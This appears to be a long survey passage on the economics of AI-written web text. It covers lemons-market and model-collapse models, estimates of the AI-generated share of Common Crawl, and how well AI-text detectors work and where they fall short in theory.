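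Improvements in AI make the outcome harder to predict. A market study described by the University of Florida (2026) finds that poor AI content hurts both consumers and professional creators, while better AI content could help both. Similarly, in the model in *Generative AI and deceptive news consumption* (2023), early AI leads readers to spend more time on clickbait and fake news, but they benefit once the technology passes a certain threshold.

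Cao expects the pressure on human producers to increase as AI improves, because buyers have less reason to check when the difference in quality is smaller. Averaging alone would ease that pressure. If the machine-written articles in the example became worth 8 instead of 2, every article would earn 8.5 at a human share of 25%, and human writers could easily cover their costs. They would fail to do so only if competition from nearly free articles pushed the price down, which could happen even if every reader knew which articles were human.

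Writers can also lose income because a chatbot has already answered the reader's question. Dai and colleagues cite studies finding that Google's AI summaries drew traffic away from publishers and that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, lost visitors after ChatGPT appeared. Those readers left because they could get answers elsewhere, not because they mistook human work for filler. To show a lemons effect, a study would have to find that readers or advertisers pay less for human-written pages when they can't tell that a person wrote them, and more once they can verify it.

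## Economic models of a text supply that feeds on itself

Cao's model starts with readers and advertisers deciding whether finding out who wrote a page is worth the trouble, since they will pay more for human writing only if it is. Other economists have modelled what happens afterwards, when today's human and AI text trains the next AI. In several of these models, the damage occurs even though everyone knows which text is AI-written, so better detectors would not prevent it.

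### When checking stops paying

Cao assumes two kinds of producer: people who have spent years learning a subject, and people who rely mainly on AI. Producers know which kind they are and decide whether to offer their work. The buyer, who could be an editor, an employer or a platform, then decides whether to check it.

Let *q_H* and *q_L* be what human and AI-based work are worth to a buyer who knows the origin of each, and let Δ*q* be the gap between them. Verification ability, *g*, runs from 0, when a check reveals nothing, to 1, when it always identifies the source. Each check costs *c_v*. The buyer checks only if

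*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c_v*

Otherwise all work earns the pooled reward

λ*q_H* + (1 − λ)*q_L*

where λ is the human share. Cao assumes that human work costs more to produce than *q_L* but less than *q_H*. Human producers could therefore make a living if buyers recognised their work, but not in a pool that consists almost entirely of AI text.

As before, let a human article be worth 10 and a machine-written one 2, and suppose that a check costs 2. Better AI text weakens the case for checking in two ways:

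| AI text | *g* | Δ*q* | Value of a check | Worth a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Harder to recognise | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Closer in value | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Both | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | No |

Checking would still be worthwhile after either change alone, but not after both. The buyer becomes less able to verify text as polished writing stops being evidence of a careful writer, and so has to trace the sources. Cao adds that training models to be helpful and avoid obvious errors makes their output even harder to distinguish from a careful person's writing.

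If writers' costs differ, those with the highest costs leave first once buyers stop checking. Take 100 human writers who each produce one page a month, at costs spread evenly between 4 and 8. With a fixed number of machine-written pages worth 2 each, the market settles as follows:

| Machine pages a month | Human pages left |
|---|---|
| 30 | 100 |
| 40 | 87 |
| 45 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 |

At 45 machine pages, a quarter of the writers have left this market. Another 15 pages would remove the rest, but someone studying the market at 45 pages would have little reason to expect that.

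The first wave of filler should make checking more worthwhile, because a check rarely catches anything when nearly every article is human. This could slow the process, but Cao's condition leaves it out. His appendix allows for it with a factor that depends on λ, which he sets to 1 in the main argument. He discusses only the later stage, when so little human work remains that looking for it is no longer worthwhile.

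Cao's evidence comes from cases where submissions have overwhelmed the people who check them. Papers that report simple correlations from one American health survey increased about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. At least 50 of 300 papers submitted to a leading AI conference contained invented citations, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. After only about 5% of security reports to cURL, an open-source software project, proved valid, its maintainer considered ending cash rewards for them, which would have penalised honest reporters for other people's invalid reports. But these examples mostly show checks failing, and none includes a count of the careful people who gave up.

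### Does a smaller quality gap mean a smaller loss?

Better machine text reduces the buyer's loss from mistaking a machine-written article for a human one. That loss is at most Δ*q*, which in the example falls from 8 to 5 when the value of a machine page rises from 2 to 5. Human writers also gain from the higher average value, as long as competition does not push the price below it. With 100 machine pages worth 2 each, all 100 writers eventually quit. If those pages are worth 5 each, the pooled reward never falls below 5, and about 81 writers stay.

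Some writers' departures also stop being a loss once machine text is good enough. A writer with a cost of 6 who produces a page worth 10 creates a net gain of 4. Replacing that page with a machine page that costs almost nothing is a loss if the machine page is worth 2, but a gain if it is worth 5. Cao accepts that replacing human work may be efficient when people only consume the result and its quality has caught up.

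He is concerned with work that others build on. He points out that machine-made cloth is not used to design looms, whereas an article written today may train the next model. If each human page were worth another 4 to future models, the writer with a cost of 6 would contribute 8, more than the machine page does. Readers do not pay for that benefit, so they have no reason to consider it when deciding whether to check. The gap in value to readers can therefore close while the gap in value for training stays wide, and Cao does not measure the training gap.

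### When saving effort harms everyone

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model this kind of harm to other people directly. In their model, people work in pairs, and each person can do the work by hand, give it to AI or do nothing. Both partners benefit equally from whatever each contributes. AI saves effort, but it performs worse as more people use it, because later models train on its output.

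In one of their examples, working by hand takes 2 units of effort and using AI takes 1.5. Work done by hand adds 2.25 to what each of the two partners receives, so if everyone works by hand, each person ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. AI work is just as good at first, so people switch. Once half of them use AI, its work adds only 1.75 for each partner. Someone who switches then saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 in results, so no one gains by switching. The partner, however, also loses 0.5 and saves nothing. The average person ends up with 2.25, compared with 2.5 before AI existed.

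Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare if people would have done the work without it and some still do it by hand. The result depends on how fast AI gets worse, which they assume rather than measure. If its performance fell by only a fifth as much, everyone would use AI and end up with 2.6, slightly more than at the start. Nobody in this model mistakes AI work for human work, so labeling AI work would not change the outcome.

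### A tax or a subsidy

*Generative AI and Data Quality* (Cai, 2026) gives a reason why later models might learn less from AI output than from human output. In the paper's economic model, firms try to match a changing target, such as what customers want. A person relies on current observations, while AI combines its own observations with records of what firms did in the past. Those records make AI more accurate, but because of them, much of its output repeats what is already in the data.

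Cai measures information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. Let γ_L be the precision of a person's own observation, γ_A that of the AI's observation, γ_S that of news available to everyone, and γ that of the historical record. A person gives their own observation a weight of γ_L/(γ_S + γ_L), while AI gives its observation a weight of γ_A/(γ_S + γ_A + γ). More AI use lowers the quality of future data if

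γ_A/γ_L < (γ_S + γ)/γ_S

For example, let γ be 2 and the other three precisions be 1. The person's observation then gets a weight of 1/2 and the AI's gets 1/4. The new information in the resulting data depends on the square of that weight, so AI output adds a quarter as much as a person's writing, even though the AI's observation is just as precise. The AI's observations would have to be three times as precise to add as much as the person's. A better historical record makes it harder for AI to add new information.

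In Cai's model, the AI receives human and AI-generated data separately and gives each the right weight, so this loss does not come from hidden quality and a perfect detector would not help. Cai leaves out a market for data because, citing Akerlof, it would probably suffer from severe adverse selection.

Cai estimates how informative AI is from a 2023 experiment in which image models trained only on the output of earlier ones. A score for the difference between generated and real images rose by about 300%. Cai's model reproduces that rise if AI's own observations are 8% as precise as a person's. This is weak evidence about web text, where AI output reaches training corpora mixed with human writing. Cai says the 8% figure probably varies between kinds of work and may be rising as AI improves.

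Cai also sets γ_S to zero for lack of data, which makes the right-hand side of the condition infinite. AI use then harms future data at any value of γ_A/γ_L, and the 8% affects only the size of the harm. Cai reports similar results with other values of γ_S after refitting the model. In the main simulation, nearly every firm adopts AI as it gets cheaper, but the data then deteriorates and the share of firms using AI falls back to roughly 70–75%.

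A firm that adopts AI ignores the effect on everyone else's data. Firms therefore use too much AI if AI companies compete and sell at cost, and Cai recommends a tax. A monopolist charges more than cost, which already reduces AI use. A monopolist that plans ahead raises the price further, because poor data would make its future product worse and harder to sell. In Cai's simulation, this higher price reduces AI use too much, so the government should subsidise AI use by about 11% of the price at first and 3% in the long run.

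Cai recommends the subsidy only when a single company protects its future data. With three AI companies that consider only current profits, Cai still recommends a tax, so concentration alone does not justify the subsidy. Cai does not model several large companies that all plan ahead, which would be closer to today's industry.

### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues argue that a model can stop improving even if fresh human text keeps arriving. A model trained on a thousand writers can average out their mistakes if each writer makes different ones, but not if they all consulted the same chatbot and repeat the same mistakes. As the chatbot gets better, people rely on it more and their writing becomes more alike, which Dai and colleagues call the "curse of precision".

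Their long-run model has original writers, who avoid the shared error, and others who depend on AI. The shared error has a variance of σ² + *rK*, where *K* is the precision of the current AI model and *r* is how strongly the shared error grows with it. Suppose that the original writers leave and the others take on the shared error in full. However much those others write, the precision of the AI model cannot exceed the value at which

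*K* = 1/(σ² + *rK*)

With σ² = 1, this limit is 1 if *r* is 0, 0.5 if *r* is 2, and 0.33 if *r* is 6.

The original writers might leave because the AI company pays one price for all text. Suppose the company already has plenty of AI-dependent text and is offered four more pages of it for every original page. Only one new page in five then improves the model, so the company will pay no more per page than a fifth of what an original page is worth. Akerlof's buyers also base their price on average quality. In his market a higher price brings in better cars, but Dai and colleagues assume that a higher price for text attracts AI-dependent writing faster than original work.

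Hidden quality matters here, unlike in the short-run part of the model, where the buyer knows how original each creator is. Dai and colleagues justify the single price by saying that originality is hard to verify when a company buys text in bulk. They acknowledge that original writers would not leave if the company could pay them more than the others.

Dai and colleagues assume two steps in their argument. They show that the price has a ceiling, but not that it is low enough to make original writers leave. A roofing contractor whose writing AI companies never paid for would not notice the ceiling. They also assume that shared error grows as AI improves, although a better chatbot might pass on fewer mistakes.

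### Paying creators through an intermediary

Dai and colleagues propose a data intermediary that would negotiate with AI companies for all creators together, much as music rights organisations do for songwriters. The intermediary is meant to counter the power of a large buyer, which would underpay creators even if the law required their consent.

Suppose each unit of original work is worth 1 to the AI company, and producing *h* units costs the creator *h*²/2. The best amount is 1 unit, since beyond that point extra work costs more than it adds. If the company offers a price *p* per unit, the creator produces *p* units, which leaves the company with a profit of *p* − *p*². This profit is highest at a price of 0.5, so the company gets only half the best amount of work. Creators whose work resembles everyone else's come closer to the best amount. In a large market of identical, unoriginal creators,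 effort is about 79% of the best level. Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty".

A price of 1 would bring forth the right amount of work but leave the company with no profit. The intermediary therefore combines a price per unit with a fixed payment. If the two sides share the gain equally and the intermediary costs nothing to run, the creator receives 1 for the work and returns a fixed 0.25:

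| | Creator's gain | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Company sets the price | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Intermediary | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Where creators differ, those who contribute more would get a larger share of the gain.

To do this, the intermediary has to know how original each creator is and what their work is worth. Dai and colleagues present the scheme as a benchmark rather than a finished policy, since it assumes away the information problem at the centre of the lemons argument. If an intermediary paid by the page and could not recognise filler, people would have a new reason to produce it.

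Paying for training data can also change how creators earn their living. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' work alongside an AI trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that she stays, because she would take her data with her if she left. Once it pays for data, it can charge more for creators' work and let her sales fall to zero. She stays as a supplier of data and earns more than before, although consumers are worse off. Her work then remains in the training data after people have stopped buying it. On the open web, the platform would have less reason to protect her sales, since a scraper can keep old copies after a writer leaves.

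### A contamination equilibrium

*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) compares a market for training data with Akerlof's market for used cars. Producers know how much of their text is human and sell it to AI developers. The contamination ratio, ρ, is the share of AI text in the supply. Akerlof took the mix of good and bad cars as given, but in this model ρ depends on what people sell and affects how good the next models are. In equilibrium, developers buy the mix that suits them best, supply equals demand, and the resulting ρ matches the one developers assumed when choosing.

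That is a reasonable way to set up the problem, but the results deserve little weight. The paper gives only sketches of its proofs, and its formula for the best subsidy for human text is hard to believe:

*s*\* = KL/(2κ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far AI text has drifted from the distribution of human text, and κ is the cost to society of each unit of drift. With a KL divergence of 0.34 and the paper's κ of 0.85, the subsidy is 0.2. If collapse becomes twice as costly, κ doubles and the subsidy falls to 0.1, so the government would spend less on human text when losing it does more harm.

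The derivation suggests the opposite. In one step, an extra unit of subsidy reduces the cost of collapse by κKL/(2*s*). If each extra unit costs the same, the best subsidy, where gain equals cost, rises in proportion to κ. The final formula omits the penalty for hidden quality, the part of the model closest to Akerlof.

The experimental support is also weaker than it looks. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov reports that model quality after *t* generations is proportional to e^(−0.183*t*ρ²), and calls this a logarithmic law although it is exponential decay. A separate experiment with web text gave 0.181 instead of 0.183. This match does not test the theory, although the paper treats it as confirmation, because 0.183 also came from fitting a curve to results.

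Dai and colleagues assume a single price for all text, which rules out one way human writing could recover. Human text becomes more valuable to developers as contamination rises, so developers who could recognise it would have a reason to pay more for it, and writers would then have a reason to return.

### What would have to be measured

The share of pages written by humans matters most among pages that compete for the same money. Many machine-written coupon pages lower the human share of a crawl, but they need not reduce what anyone earns from articles about roofs. The human share of the whole web could therefore be low while most writers' incomes were safe, or high while human writers were leaving one subject.

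Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as the buyer's ability to verify quality. In the first example, a buyer with a *g* of 0.3 and a Δ*q* of 5 would pay up to 1.5 for a check, but not 2. An automatic detector that costs a fraction of a cent could therefore be worthwhile even if it were much less reliable than an editor. The quality gap has to be measured separately for readers and for the models that train on the text, because the two can diverge.

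How writers respond can matter more than any of these. In the example with 60 machine pages, all 100 writers left because their costs ranged from 4 to 8. If the costs had ranged from 4 to 5, the pooled reward would have been 7 and nobody would have left.

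## How much of the crawled web is AI-written

The economic models depend on the human share of a pool of text, which researchers can now estimate for the web. The broadest estimate, by Visokay and colleagues, uses 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. In the latest snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. That share barely changed until early 2023, then rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

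The estimate covers only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. About 42% of what the crawler captured over the whole period has less text than that. The team ran an open version of the detector Pangram on every remaining page. On pages containing English, it also ran Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to two language models.

Raw counts of flagged pages would have been misleading. On pages from before 2022, the Pangram model wrongly flagged as AI-written 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. These errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have caused them. The team's model corrects for these errors and for AI text that the detectors miss.

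The resulting 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the real uncertainty. In later crawls, a rise in flags can mean more AI text or more mistakes, and it's impossible to tell which from the flags alone. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. Fifteen versions of their model with this assumption give a share between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change in error rates gives 27.7% but fits the data much worse. In a small trial, they instead let the false-positive rate drift gradually. That version fitted about as well, but its final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how freely the rate could drift. The second detector, Binoculars, does little to reduce this uncertainty, since in recent crawls it also flagged only 8–13% of what the Pangram model flagged.

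### Link position, domain type and language

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a domain and how well linked those sites are. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest tier. The two lowest tiers consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Differences in language, page length and domain type explain very little of the gap between the tiers.

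The two lowest tiers account for about 79% of the rise in AI text since December 2021, mainly because they are so large, with 70.5% of pages. Over the whole period, the top tier held only 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of the total PageRank, which approximates how often someone following links at random would land there. Such a reader would come across AI text less often than a curator who picks pages at random.

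Domain type matters too. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay for the Pew Research Center, found much less AI text overall but a similar pattern across domains:

| Domain | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
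| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The 0.8% for .gov comes from about five pages out of 669, too few to say whether AI text is spreading on government sites. The larger study does find an increase of 4 percentage points there since December 2021.

AI text is more common on English pages than on others. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 32.8% of pages only in English and 17.0% of pages with no English. The estimate for pages with no English is less certain, and ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across versions of their model. AI text is also more common on longer pages, appearing on 30.2% of those with 300 words or more and 15.2% of those under 150. Curators measure a training corpus in tokens, and longer pages contribute more of them, so AI text could make up a larger share of the corpus than a count of pages suggests. Part of the difference by length may be an error, however, because detectors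 work worst on short texts and the model assumes that they miss AI text equally often at every length.

### Pages, sites and new articles

Bestvater and colleagues took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages from the July 2026 crawl. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. The 35% figure is less representative because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, which leaves at most about 1,500 dated pages in the July sample.

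*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites, calling a site AI-dominated if a model wrote most of its informative prose. Sites whose owners wrote the text and had a chatbot polish it don't count. The study judged each site by 15 pages with enough English prose, so sites with fewer were left out. It dated each site by the earliest page in its sample. Of the sites from early 2026, which were therefore roughly the new ones, 20.9% were AI-dominated. Across all 117,069 sites from 2020 to 2026, the share was 7.3%. In a separate sample of 18,169 sites from Bing's results for how-to searches in 2025, it was 13.6%.

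He and Govindan treat these figures as minimums because they relied on Binoculars, which misses much of the text from the newest models. In September 2026 they built 67 sites with the latest version of a commercial AI website builder, and their method missed every one. Such misses may be why the share of sites they classify as AI-dominated peaks at 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and then dips.

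*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines newly published English-language sites in the Internet Archive, using one page from each. Its main result, as reported in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, is that about 35% of new sites were fully or partly AI-generated by mid-2025.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) gives the highest figure, classifying 49.9% of new articles in the first quarter of 2026 as AI-generated. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and listicles selected from Common Crawl and averaged the results. It counted an article as AI-generated if AI accounted for most of it.

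| Source | What it counted | AI share | Corrected for detector errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | 35% | No |
| He and Govindan | Sites from early 2026 | 20.9% | No |
| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing how-to results, 2025 | 13.6% | No |
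| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | 35% | No |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% | No |

Even the highest of these figures is far below an earlier forecast. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

Counting sites can give a very different answer from counting pages. He and Govindan found 18 AI-dominated sites that all earned money through one advertising account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and together they had more than 290,000 posts. They add only 18 to a count of sites, but in a count of articles they can outweigh the sites of thousands of roofing contractors. This may help explain why, in 2025, Graphite found about 50% and Dolezal and colleagues found 35%. Articles may also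 contain more AI text than other new pages because they are the kind of page that companies publish to attract visitors.

Definitions of AI text differ too, but this may matter less. In Graphite's sample, GPTZero labelled only 6.4% of the articles as a mixture of human and AI writing, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9%. However, Graphite did not test how well the detectors recognise an AI draft that a person has rewritten, so they may have labelled some mixed articles as human.

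The two 35% figures match partly by coincidence, because they cover different periods. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for sites that were new in mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues include everything dated after November 2022, much of which appeared when AI text was still rare.

### Why one study found 10% and another 24%

For English pages in Common Crawl, Visokay and colleagues report that 32.8% are AI-written, more than three times the 10% in the other study. Their 24% figure covers all languages, and AI text is more common in English, so comparing 24% with 10% understates the gap between the studies.

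Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues dropped those with little main text. The Pew Research Center's methodology for the essay mentions no minimum length, so its sample presumably includes pages with little on them besides a menu or a login form. Suppose that 58% of English pages have enough text, as in the crawls overall, and that the rest contain no AI text. The share among all English pages is then

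0.58 × 32.8% = 19%

The two studies also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first, whereas Bestvater and colleagues used Common Crawl's plain-text version, which includes menus and footers. This extra text may make a generated article look more human. Visokay and colleagues estimate that, without text extraction, their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages. They write that this range "brackets" the 10%, but 10% lies below it, so at least three percentage points remain unexplained.

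The threshold for calling a page AI may account for some of the remaining difference. Both teams used the same open Pangram model, which gives each page a score from 0 to 1. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages that scored at least 0.2, a threshold chosen to bring their results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector. About 1% of their pages from before ChatGPT reached it, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the other study. This suggests that their test was stricter and would miss more AI text, which they did not correct for. The month between the two samples explains less than one percentage point of the difference.

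The higher figure is more relevant to a curator. Pipelines like the one for Olmo 3 extract the main text and discard very short pages, so the pages left to filter are more like those Visokay and colleagues examined. The 10% is a better guide to a raw crawl, which includes menus and nearly empty pages, although the real share is probably somewhat higher than that.

### A plateau in new articles

Graphite's figure has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) treats this as a sign that "AI content hasn't overtaken the web after all". But Visokay and colleagues found that AI text in the crawl was growing faster over roughly the same period than it had before.

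Both can be true, because a crawl contains old pages as well as new ones. Suppose that 11 out of 100 pages contain AI text, which is roughly the share that the growth rates imply for January 2025. Each year 20 pages picked at random drop out and 20 new ones replace them, half of them AI-written. After one year the number of AI pages is

11 − 2.2 + 10 = 18.8

and after two years it is about 25. The share more than doubles even though new pages are no more likely to be AI-written than before. If this continued, the share would keep rising towards 50%, but more slowly each year.

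The example comes close to the actual rise, from about 11% to 24% in 19 months. But the figure of 20 pages replaced each year is an assumption, and English articles are not typical of all new pages. AI text has levelled off in articles but may still be spreading on other kinds of page, such as small-business pages.

### Filler, corpora and the amount of human writing

None of these studies measured how much of the AI text is filler. The closest is a study by He and Govindan, which looked at why people run AI-dominated sites. In their Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of these sites had a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service to sell, compared with 59.9% of other sites. But that group includes the sites of plumbers and health clinics, which describe their services and let customers book appointments. An AI-written page of this kind may be accurate.

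Other sites in the study look much more like filler. The 18 sites with the shared advertising account credit all their articles to invented authors. Another 32 nearly identical sites carry no advertisements but link to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings. AI-dominated sites seem to depend more on one-off visits, since 3.1% of them have subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6% of other sites. Reputation does little to protect human writers who compete for such visits.

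The share of AI text in a crawl also differs from the share in a training corpus. Some AI text gets through the filters. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports results from another detector on two filtered datasets, FineWeb and Nemotron. The average estimated probability that a text was AI-generated was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. This average doesn't measure the share of AI text or how much of it the filters removed. Corpora that pool many crawls should also have a smaller share of AI text than the latest crawl. The crawls behind Olmo 3 end in 2024, when the share was no more than about 11%, and most of them are older than ChatGPT.

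These percentages also can't show that people write less. A crawl holds a limited number of pages, so AI pages can displace human ones that are still online. In the 100-page example, the number of human pages falls from 89 to 75 in two years, which could happen even if people published as much as ever. Common Crawl also misses most text behind paywalls and logins, so writers who move their work there would seem to have stopped writing.

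He and Govindan have some evidence about human output. They compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites, and the later pages looked clearly more machine-written on 14% of them. When they shuffled the dates, the figure was about 1%. One site about employee benefits kept the same author's name and topics, but its newer posts are shorter and more formulaic. In such cases human writing declines even though no publisher has left. This resembles Akerlof's point about sellers' incentive to lower quality, but owners may also switch because AI is cheaper.

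They also counted new pages on sites from the Bing sample that had been active throughout 2020–2022. After ChatGPT's release, the typical AI-dominated site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages as before, while the typical other site had 0.7 times as many. A 30% fall on mostly human sites would be important evidence for the lemons argument if AI text had caused it. But some of these sites would have slowed down anyway, and the counts depend on how often the Internet Archive captured each site.

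## Whether curators can recognise AI-written text

A curator can't decide which pages to drop from an estimate of how much AI text a crawl contains. If curators could easily identify those pages, one of Akerlof's conditions would no longer hold, because buyers could see what they were getting. Detectors partly make this possible, but they identify AI text rather than filler. A curator who discards every flagged page will lose a company's accurate AI-written manual along with the two hundred articles on leaks.

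### Trained classifiers and predictability scores

The open Pangram model is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained further on labelled examples to sort English text into human, AI-edited and fully AI-generated. Such a detector does best on text like its examples. Visokay and colleagues found that the Pangram model's results were nearly perfect on the collection that supplied its training texts. When they left that collection out, the share of fully AI-generated English texts it caught fell from 90% to about 73%.

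Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It uses two closely related language models and measures the text's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to one of them. AI text tends to have low perplexity, because a model mostly picks words that other models also rate as likely. But an AI-written page about a rare kind of roof tile contains unusual words, which could make it look human. Binoculars therefore divides the perplexity by a second number, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other at the same points in the text. A low ratio suggests that the text is AI-written. Text that the models have memorised, such as the Bible, also gets a low ratio, so a site that hosts it looks AI-written too.

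Visokay and colleagues compared the two detectors on several collections of texts with known authorship:

| AI texts caught | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated, English | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Written by people together with AI | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| Not in English | 36.3% | 15.1% |

The top row comes from RAID, a large benchmark of texts mostly from 2023 models. Binoculars misses 20% of its AI texts if the curator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, and 27% if the curator accepts only 1%. It also does worse on shorter texts, and on another dataset it missed 4% of texts with 256 tokens and 20% of those with 128.

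Benchmarks can make detectors look better than they are. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human benchmark texts, but they had to correct for a rate of 4.5% on real English-only pages. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, found a different flaw in DetectRL, a popular benchmark. About 95% of its texts from one Claude model began with a phrase such as "Here is", left over from the chatbot's reply, and detectors trained on those texts learned to rely on the phrases. Anyone who reads a page before posting it can delete such traces, though some publishers leave them in. He and Govindan found a site whose car-maintenance guides all began with a stray formatting code from a chatbot.

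Text that AI has partly edited is even harder to recognise. For the OpAI-Bench benchmark, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI models edit human documents in eight rounds, until AI had rewritten every sentence. Fast-DetectGPT, another detector based on predictability, flagged about 16% of the original student essays as AI, but only 8% once AI had edited half the sentences. Missing such text matters less to a curator than to a teacher, since the content of a half-edited page still comes largely from a person.

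### Fifteen pages instead of one

A curator can avoid many of these errors by judging whole sites, as He and Govindan's method, DeGenTWeb, does. The first of its three stages extracts the main text of each page and discards pages with fewer than 200 tokens of English. It also discards pages that consist mostly of lists, fragments or repetition, and pages whose text largely appears elsewhere on the same site. Only 20.7% of pages in their recent Common Crawl sample passed all these filters.

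Binoculars then scores 15 of the remaining pages from each site. The method takes the 10th percentile of these scores, the 20th and so on up to the 90th, and a simple classifier combines the nine values into one verdict on the site. To train and test the classifier, He and Govindan used 10,000 sites from 2014 as human examples. They made AI examples by copying 1,172 of these sites and replacing the main text with text from eight language models.

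| Method | Human sites wrongly flagged | AI-dominated sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| One filtered page per site | 0.70% | 15.2% |
| 15 English pages, no other filters | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| 15 pages, all filters | 0.12% | 1.5% |

The error rates were no higher than these in nine out of ten test runs. The method also missed fewer than 3% of the sites that He and Govindan built with two commercial website builders in 2025. It rarely flagged human text as AI-written just because a chatbot had polished it.

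The gain depends on having enough pages by the same author. After filtering, two-thirds of the remaining sites had fewer than 15 pages, so the method did not classify them. A roofing contractor's site with four pages of advice would go unclassified. A site where half the articles are human-written and half are machine-written would get a single label that is wrong for many of its pages.

### The newest models and the price of a better detector

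These low error rates apply to older models. The 67 test sites that the method missed in September 2026 came from Wix, a website builder that had just changed its software. Their typical page had a Binoculars score of 0.97, well into the human range, compared with 0.86 for the Wix sites from 2025. He and Govindan then made seven test sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The method missed every site written by five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It missed at most 29% of the sites from each of three others, including DeepSeek V3.2. Switching to another open detector helped somewhat, but the best one, which compares a text with a model's rewrite of it, still missed 43% of the new Wix sites.

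Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 texts that He and Govindan gave it, which were 660 of the new Wix posts and 660 pages from 2014. Any single threshold on the Binoculars score would have misclassified at least 37.5% of them. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged only two.

The obstacle is the price. He and Govindan put the cost of checking 100,000 sites at about $300 with Binoculars and more than $100,000 with Pangram. At 15 pages a site, that is about 0.02 cents a page with Binoculars and 7 cents with Pangram. Checking all 3.15 billion web documents in the final Olmo 3 mix would cost about $630,000 at the lower price and over $200 million at the higher one. By Cao's condition, a curator should pay for a check only if they expect it to save more than it costs, and 7 cents is a lot to spend on one page among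 billions.

Judging whole sites can cost much less than checking every page. The 18 sites that share an advertising account have over 290,000 posts, but checking 15 pages from each site would take only 270 checks and cost about $20. Per page removed, the biggest producers of filler are therefore far cheaper to catch than small sites, at least while each big producer keeps its articles on a few sites.

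### The limits in theory

A better detector can always replace one that fails, unless AI text becomes so similar to human text that there is nothing left to detect. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit that applies to every detector and depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and AI text. For any set of possible texts, a human text and an AI text each have some probability of falling in the set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities that any set can give. It is 0 if people and AI produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

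For any detector, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate must add up to at least 1 − TV. If TV is 0.1, a curator who accepts 1% false positives can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Taking all possible thresholds together gives the bound

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.875, and at a TV of 0.1 it is about 0.6. Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to fail as models learn to write more like people.

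Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but dispute the conclusion. It applies to a single text, and a detector often has several from the same source. With *n* independent texts, the distance between the two possible sources grows roughly as

TV*ₙ* ≈ 1 − e^(−*nI*)

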